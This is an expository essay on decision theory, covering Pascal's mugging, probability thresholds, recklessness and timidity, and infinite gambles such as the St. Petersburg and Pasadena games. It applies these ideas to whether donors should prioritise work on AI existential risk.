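Each trade the devil offers multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a thousandth, so each seems to be an improvement. But after 50,000 trades she is almost certain to die that night. A theory is reckless if it implies that she should make every trade, because it then ranks even the tiniest chance of a large enough good above any sure good. A theory is timid if it implies that she should refuse one of the trades, however large the devil makes the next prize. The only way to avoid both is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

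Expected value theory is reckless if value is unbounded. Buchak's theory is also reckless if utility is unbounded, since a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in the weight of its probability. Bounded utility and tail discounting are timid, but a timid agent may still take terrible risks. With Buffon's threshold, a tail discounter accepts 9,205 trades before she refuses one. By then she has exchanged a guaranteed year for about one chance in 10,000.

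Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories reject obvious improvements. Suppose a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would clearly be better if 99 out of every 100 winning draws saved 10,000 lives and the other saved 999. Repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, 99 out of every 100 winning draws save 10^1,003 lives and the other saves nobody. So a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives is better than a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000, and a timid theory has to deny this for some such numbers. A tail discounter rejects the first change if the original chance of winning is just above her threshold. The chance of saving 10,000 then falls below the threshold, so she ignores the extra 9,000 lives and counts only the one fewer life saved in the remaining winning draws.

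### Paying to keep what one has

Kosonen shows how a dealer could take money from someone who ignores small probabilities. Suppose her threshold is one in 10,000 and she values every extra dollar equally. She holds a ticket with one chance in 6,000 of winning $1,000. The dealer says that if the ticket wins, he will offer to swap the $1,000 for an even chance of $1 million. She knows she would accept, so her ticket now amounts to one chance in 12,000 of $1 million, which she counts as nothing. The dealer then offers, for a cent, to replace it with an identical ticket and withdraw the later offer. She pays, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing both offers.

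She could avoid this by resolving to refuse the swap and sticking to her plan. Kosonen answers with a second case. The agent has one chance in 4,000 of facing a gamble with a one-in-three chance of disaster and otherwise a trivial gain. If she does not face the gamble, she gets the trivial gain anyway. The dealer promises that if the gamble comes up, she can decline it and get nothing. Beforehand, the disaster has a probability of one in 12,000, so she ignores it and pays the dealer to withdraw his promise. To save that money, she would have to resolve to face a one-in-three chance of disaster for a trivial gain when she could walk away for free, which is a lot to accept for the sake of consistency. But Kosonen adds that agents with unbounded utilities are open to money pumps too, so this is not a reason to go back to the ordinary rule without a ceiling.

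Cibinel raised a related difficulty in 2023. Some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a way to tell which ones matter. According to Tarsney's report of the result, ignoring small probabilities can avoid recklessness only if the agent's preferences are cyclic.

### The risk of an AI catastrophe and the effect of one act

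Published estimates of the risk from AI are well above all of these thresholds. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's 2020 figure of one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and a median expert estimate of 5 per cent from a survey published in 2018. She also cites one in 1,000, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave in 2021 as a very conservative figure. These estimates are judgements, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. But a new estimate would have to be below one in 10,000 to fall under even the highest threshold, which is Buffon's.

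Dividing the time into shorter periods can bring a risk below a probability threshold. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Pascal's mugging points out that a 1 per cent risk per century is only about one in 5 billion per minute. Tail discounting prevents risks from being dismissed this way. Kosonen argues that it would take human extinction into account even if extinction were very improbable, because some futures are worse than extinction and others better, and neither group is negligible. Extinction then lies somewhere in the middle of the ranking of outcomes, where the agent ignores nothing.

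The effect of one person's work can be far smaller. Kosonen reports an estimate that NASA's Spaceguard survey, which tracks asteroids, reduced the risk of extinction by at least one in 2 quadrillion for every $100 it spent, which happens to be Monton's threshold. If he applied the threshold to the difference a donation makes, he would have to ignore a gift of $50 and count one of $200. Someone who gives to AI safety or works on it may face the same problem.

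Applying the threshold to each small effect separately would be a mistake. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. Likewise, many small donations may together make a difference that none is likely to make alone.

Tarsney thinks we should care about how things turn out rather than about the difference we make ourselves. He compares two choices, shown here with a prize of a million units.

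| Choice | Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot (state 2 has a probability of 0.000002) | Sure gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gamble | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Small shift (state 2 has a probability of 0.500001) | Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 | 500,000 |
| | Better odds | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,001 |

In both choices the agent can give up a sure gain of 1 unit to raise the chance of the large prize by two in a million, which increases expected value by 1 unit overall. The chance rises from zero to two in a million in the first choice, and from 49.9999 to 50.0001 per cent in the second. Tarsney classes AI risk with the second choice.

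A tail discounter with Buffon's threshold takes the sure gain in the first choice because she ignores the million units. In the second choice, no state is improbable enough to ignore, so she prefers the better odds, as an expected value maximiser would. With Buchak's r(p) = p², the case for the shift can be even stronger, because at a 90 per cent chance of survival, a small increase in that chance gets about 1.8 times its ordinary weight.

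Bounded utility can have the same effect. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in 1,000 and utility will be close to its upper bound if humanity survives. Saving a life for certain then adds much utility only in the one case in 1,000 where humanity dies out, so a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may be worth more than saving the life.

Tarsney does describe a rule, quantile discounting, under which an agent always refuses such shifts if they are small enough. The agent lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and prefers the option that does better almost everywhere along the line, however badly it does in the rest. But this leads to circular preferences. Imagine 10,000 equally likely states of the world, with 10,001 happy years in each. One change adds a year in every state and then takes 10,001 years from the first state. The agent prefers the result, because the change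 makes things worse with a probability of only one in 10,000. For the same reason, the agent prefers to repeat the change for the second state, the third and so on. By the end, every state has gained 10,000 years and lost 10,001, so the agent is certain to have one year less than at the start.

Tarsney considers this a serious problem, though a lower threshold makes the circle longer, and a threshold of 10^−15 would require at least 10^15 steps. He concludes that people who dislike recklessness should accept that some pairs of gambles can't be ranked. An agent could then turn down many small shifts in probability, as long as her earlier choices don't commit her to accepting the next one. On this view, it may be reasonable to accept an argument for prioritizing AI, but not required.

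### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Critics can point out that one person working on AI risk will almost certainly not affect whether a catastrophe happens, and that only the size of the future makes the effort look worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, have compared accepting long odds with wearing a seatbelt. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt is sensible but denies that this justifies any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, whereas giving priority to AI risk may mean giving up the certainty of saving lives.

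On the other side, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the use of the name "Pascal's mugging" for "any argument involving low probabilities and huge stakes", including arguments about unsafe AI. The criticism is fair when the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or even one in 1,000, because the mugger's story is far less probable than that. The comparison is closer if the claim is that one donation changes the odds by 10^−20, because the donor is then relying on a number she has no good way of estimating, much as Pascal did.

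Some replies to the mugger need no threshold. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that a commitment to ignore blackmail deals with threats like the one in Yudkowsky's version. This commitment doesn't help with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response, modelled on the objection that Pascal's wager overlooks rival gods. If Pascal takes one stranger's offer seriously, he should also consider the many other ways keeping his wallet might bring a vast reward. As with the two grocery shops in Balfour's story, this response is weaker when there is evidence for one side, as there may be for work on AI.

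Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom in 2009 that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised reward grows. This would restore the defence that Pascal lost by naming a single probability. But Pascal may give some small probability to the mugger's having unlimited power, and Kosonen points out that the mugger can then always promise enough to make up for the low probability. She rejects a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise, as with the bank's promise.

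The Effective Altruism Forum's page describes a prior like Baumann's, under which the chance that someone can affect 10^n people is about one in 10^n. A donor who hopes to affect 10^16 future lives would then start with an expected effect of about one life. She could reply that the figure comes from estimates of how long humanity might last, not from a stranger's promise, but she would still need strong evidence that her own work affects so many people.

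This prior also makes the expected number of people affected infinite, because credence doesn't fall faster than the reward grows. A one in 10 chance of affecting 10 people adds one person to the expected number, a one in 100 chance of affecting 100 adds another, and so on without end, as in the St. Petersburg game.

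## Responses that accept or replace an infinite expectation: relative and weak expectations and the Pasadena game

Some philosophers also leave the prizes and probabilities of the St. Petersburg game as they are and accept that its expectation is infinite. They then have to explain why anyone should pay so much to play, and how to compare gambles that each have an infinite expectation.

### Accepting the infinite price

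Martin tries to make infinite value seem less strange by imagining a cash machine that pays its owner any sum she types in, as often as she likes and at no charge. He thinks a buyer should be willing to pay any price for it, as long as she can pay later with money from the machine. In his view the game differs only in that its payouts are uncertain, so any price is reasonable for the game too.

That difference matters more than he allows. The machine's owner can always get her money back by typing in a larger sum, whereas someone who pays a million dollars for the game gets a single prize, which is almost always worth less than that. The machine is also clearly better than the game, because its owner can withdraw whatever the game would have paid and then withdraw more.

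Hájek and Nover have a better argument, which Peterson quotes. Suppose the casino stops after ten flips and pays nothing if heads has not come up. Each of the ten possible prizes adds 1 unit to the expected value, so this version is worth 10. A version that stops after a million flips is worth a million. However the coin lands, the full game pays at least as much as any of these versions, and sometimes more, so it must be worth more than every finite amount. The argument requires no infinite sum, only the expected values of finite gambles and the principle of dominance, that an option is preferable to another if it is sure to do at least as well and may do better. Anyone who wants to put a finite price on the game has to reject one of these or deny that the prizes can keep growing.

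In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce pointed out a problem with accepting the infinite value. A player who accepts it prefers the game to any prize she could win from it. If she won a million units, she would gladly give them back to play again. Joyce called this absurd for someone who values wagers only as a way of increasing her fortune.

Infinite values also make it hard to rank options, as with the two doors that might lead to a St. Petersburg game. In one of Martin's examples, a person's chance of heaven starts at zero, and God raises it by one percentage point for each good deed. If heaven has infinite value, one deed is worth as much as a hundred, so she might as well stop after the first. Martin calls that conclusion crazy, but he still leans towards Michael Clark's view that the St. Petersburg paradox seems to be one "which we have to swallow".

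### Comparing games by their differences

In 2008 Mark Colyvan described the Petrograd game, which always pays 1 unit more than the St. Petersburg game. It is obviously better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so the usual rule is indifferent between them. Colyvan proposed comparing the two options in each state of the world before adding anything up. The relative expectation of option A over option B is

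p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + p₃(a₃ − b₃) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, and a₁ and b₁ are what A and B pay in that state. If the sum is positive, A is the better choice.

| Game | Heads on flip 1 (1/2) | Flip 2 (1/4) | Flip 3 (1/8) | Flip 4 (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Petrograd | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Leningrad | 2 | 4 | 8 + a St. Petersburg game | 16 |
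| Leningradskij | 2 | 4 + a St. Petersburg game | 8 | 16 |

Every difference between the first two games is 1, so Petrograd wins by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Dominance gives the same verdict. But suppose Petrograd pays 1 unit less than St. Petersburg when the first heads comes on the 100th flip. Dominance no longer applies, while relative expectation still favours Petrograd by

(1 − 2^−100) − 2^−100 = 1 − 2^−99.

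(Peterson's text has 1 − 2^−100, which would be right if the two games paid the same on that flip.)

In 2013, Peterson found two games that relative expectation cannot rank. In the Leningrad game, the player also gets to play a St. Petersburg game if the first heads comes on the third flip. In Leningradskij, she gets this bonus if the first heads comes on the second flip, which is twice as likely. Leningradskij should be better, but its relative expectation over Leningrad includes 1/4 × ∞ − 1/8 × ∞, which is undefined. Treating the bonus as more coin flips with finite prizes doesn't help, because the gains and the losses then each add up to infinity.

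Relative expectation also fails in simpler cases. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, points out that the method works only if the two games share a coin. If they use separate coins, sometimes one game has the longer run and sometimes the other, and again both the gains and the losses are infinite. The formula also gives each state a single probability, so it doesn't apply when the choice changes the odds. In Meacham's example, someone can bet 1 unit or 2 units that a friend's coin will land tails. If she bets 2, the friend helps her by using a coin that lands tails two-thirds of the time. Ordinary expected utility values the larger bet at 2/3 of a unit and the smaller one at zero, but relative expectation can't compare them.

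Peterson's Moscow game uses a coin that lands heads only 40 per cent of the time, so long runs are more common than in the St. Petersburg game. For any amount, the player is at least as likely to win that much or more as in the St. Petersburg game, and for some amounts more likely, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance. Peterson thinks
 this fails if the Moscow game pays 1 unit less on the 100th flip, but it still holds, because a Moscow run lasts beyond 100 flips about 40 million times as often as a St. Petersburg run lasts at least 100. Adding a tiny chance of winning nothing to the Moscow game would break the dominance, though the game would still seem better.

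Paul Bartha's theory uses ratios. It measures the utility of x against a better option y and a baseline z:

(u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

For infinite games, the agent's preferences between lotteries replace these numbers. Let Petrograd+ pay 2 units more than St. Petersburg. If the agent finds Petrograd exactly as good as an even chance of Petrograd+ or St. Petersburg, Petrograd's relative utility is 1/2. Oddly, two lotteries can have the same relative utility even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. Meacham adds that no advice follows from the theory until someone supplies those preferences. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that neither relative expectation nor Bartha's theory solves all the problems.

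### The Pasadena game

In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game, which does not have even an infinite expectation. As before, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even.

| Flips until heads | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
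| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.67 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 6.40 | 1/5 | 0.78 |

The total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, which is about 0.69. That looks like a fair price until one adds the same terms in another order. Take one gain, then two losses, and so on:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

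Combining each gain with the loss right after it gives

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each term is now half of the matching term in the original series, so the total is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. The rearrangement still includes every original term. The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, and Bernhard Riemann proved that one can rearrange such a series to reach any total.

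Nover and Hájek object to adding the terms in the order of the flips, though that order may seem natural. In their story, the casino writes each payoff on a card ("if the first heads is on toss 1, we pay you $2"), drops the cards and stacks them in a new order. The cards still describe the same game, so its value shouldn't depend on how they are stacked.

Their Altadena game pays 1 unit more than the Pasadena game for every outcome. If the same coin tosses determine both payoffs, relative expectation ranks Altadena higher by 1. It cannot rank playing Pasadena against not playing, because not playing pays nothing and the payoff differences are therefore just the Pasadena payoffs. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) concluded that the existing axioms of decision theory do not settle the game's value and suggested that further axioms might.

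### Averages over many plays

The best-known attempt to settle it dates from 2008. Kenny Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations*, looked at what happens to a player's average payoff over many plays. For an ordinary gamble, two mathematical laws connect this average with the expected value. The strong law of large numbers concerns a series of plays that never ends, and according to it the average converges to the expected value with probability one. The weak law concerns a fixed number of plays. If that number is large enough, the average will very probably be close to the expected value. (Peterson's text has a stray "not" that reverses this.)

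The Pasadena game has no expected value, but its average payoff still converges to ln 2 in the sense of the weak law of large numbers. In a million plays, a run of 20 flips should occur about once. The player loses about 52,000 units on it, which lowers her average by only 0.05. Over more plays, the longest runs likely to occur affect the average even less, and much longer ones probably won't occur. The common outcomes therefore determine the average, and they correspond to the early terms of the expectation series. This gives Easwaran a reason to add the terms in that order, however the payoff cards are arranged.

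The strong law fails because an endless series contains rare payoffs large enough to repeatedly push the average far from ln 2. A player who may stop whenever she likes can therefore almost certainly make any profit she wants, whatever each play costs. Easwaran holds that the weak expectation should guide choice and that the fair price is ln 2.

His method does not give the St. Petersburg game a finite price. In that game, a run of 20 flips raises the average over a million plays by about 1 unit, and a run of 30 flips does the same over a billion plays. The jumps do not shrink as the series gets longer, so the average tends to keep climbing. In a simulation that Martin reproduces, the average was around $5 after 1,300 plays and about $7.75 after 20,000. (The graph starts at $1, so its prizes must be half the standard size.)

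It is not obvious why someone who plays only once should care about weak expectations. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Even in the original game, the average payoff approaches ln 2 extremely slowly, and a player would need more than 10^28 plays for a 90 per cent chance of an average within 0.1 of that value. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, also deny that weak expectations should guide choice at all, and propose bounding utility instead.

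Bartha devised the Arroyo game to show that the method doesn't always work. With probability 1/(n(n + 1)), the player wins n + 1 units if n is odd and loses n + 1 units if n is even. (Peterson's text prints the probability as 1/(n + 1), but those numbers add up to more than one.) Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, the same series as before, but large payoffs are more common in this game. In any long series of N plays, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one payoff larger than N, which is enough to move the average by more than one unit. That chance doesn't shrink towards zero as N grows, so the game has no weak expectation.

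In 2014 Easwaran made a broader proposal, which is to count only payoffs up to some size, whether gains or losses, and then let that size grow without limit. According to Meacham, this also handles the Arroyo game, but Easwaran was agnostic about the proposal because he had no principled argument for it.

Peterson's last objection uses an infinite population in which the first person has a utility of 1, the second −1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The total utility depends on the order in which one counts the people. The case involves no chance and nothing to repeat, so an average over many plays can't settle which order is right.

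### Later attempts to rank such gambles

Meacham repairs relative expectation by matching payoffs by rank instead of state by state. He lines up each game's payoffs from worst to best, giving each a length equal to its probability, and compares the games at every point along the line. Petrograd is then ahead by 1 everywhere, even if the games use separate coins. The method also ranks Leningradskij above Leningrad once the bonus game is spelled out flip by flip. To compare the Pasadena game with staying at home, he adds Easwaran's 2014 proposal.

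One verdict of Meacham's theory is hard to accept. Suppose a player may keep her St. Petersburg prize or stake it on a fair coin, for double or nothing. If she decides beforehand to stake it, she has a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, as in the original game, but the 1/2 chance of 2 units becomes a 1/2 chance of nothing. The theory therefore counts the double-or-nothing version as worse by 1 unit, although staking any particular prize would be fair. Meacham accepts this and says that some principles that hold for finite gambles fail for infinite ones.

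Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, think the problem is the preferences that make the St. Petersburg game so valuable. Their character Lin owns a ticket for the game. Someone across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game, plus $100. The round trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She now prefers her own ticket, as she would have whatever the other ticket had won, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. In a variant, she pays $50 to keep anyone from telling her what her own ticket won.

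Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of cases, and one option is at least as good as another in every case, then that option is at least as good overall. Leonard Savage's theory already requires this for finite lists, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for it, such as avoiding sure losses, apply equally to infinite ones. Meacham's verdict on double or nothing also violates the principle.

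The principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. This is close to a ceiling on utility, but it still allows infinite value. Someone can, without inconsistency, find a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and so prefer any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for certain. Joyce's argument against infinite utilities assumed that there is only one size of infinity.

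Russell and Isaacs are unsure about their own conclusion. An imaginary Methuselah might prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, provided the extra life is long enough. His preferences seem fine to them, but if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, he is open to the same losses as Lin.

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, extend the problem to infinitely many people. A hotel owner with infinitely many guests can either play one St. Petersburg game whose prize goes to every guest, or give 2 units to the first guest, 4 to the second, 8 to the third and so on. Each guest has a higher expected utility from the game. But if the first heads comes on flip 3, the game gives everyone 8 units, while the fixed gifts give two guests less than that and infinitely many guests more. Something similar happens wherever the coin stops,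 so the game, though better for every guest in expectation, seems sure to turn out worse overall. Hong and Russell prove a similar conflict from much weaker assumptions, which Buchak's theory and many theories that neglect small probabilities also satisfy.

### Infinite gambles and AI risk

Hájek and Smithson illustrate contagion with a choice between pizza and Chinese food. If there is any chance that dinner will involve a Pasadena game, neither meal has an expected value and the diner cannot choose. Peterson does not apply this to AI, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets would face the same problem, and Bostrom's 100 million expected lives would give her no reason to choose AI safety.

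The donor can face this problem even if she doesn't believe any casino offers such games. Under the prior on the Effective Altruism Forum's page, the expected number of people she can affect is already infinite. If she could as easily harm those people as help them, the expected gains and losses are both infinite, much as in the Pasadena game.

Relative expectation removes part of the problem. If a vast gamble will pay out the same amount in each state whatever the donor does, it cancels out of the comparison, as the St. Petersburg prizes do when one compares that game with Petrograd. If AI work would save 80 lives in expectation and the nets would save 50, AI work is better by 30 expected lives.

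But people who want to prevent extinction hope to change how the largest gamble turns out. If a surviving humanity has some chance of a future with infinite expected value, AI work affects the chance of getting there, and the choice looks more like the Leningrad games. In some states the work prevents extinction, and in others it backfires and causes it. Even if the donor thinks prevention is a thousand times more likely, the sum still contains infinity minus infinity. If she were certain that the work could not backfire and that the nets had no effect on extinction, relative expectation would rank AI work as infinitely better than saving any finite number of lives.

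Meacham's method would give an answer even if the work might backfire. It would favour whichever option made the infinite future more likely, however small the difference, and regardless of how many lives each option saved along the way. This is the same recklessness as before, but with an infinite prize. Weak expectations don't avoid the problem, because they rely on an average over a long series of plays and humanity has only one future.

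Russell and Isaacs's principle would rule out a future whose possible values keep doubling without end. At some point, then, saving twice as many people could no longer be twice as good. They find this especially hard to accept when other people's lives are at stake.
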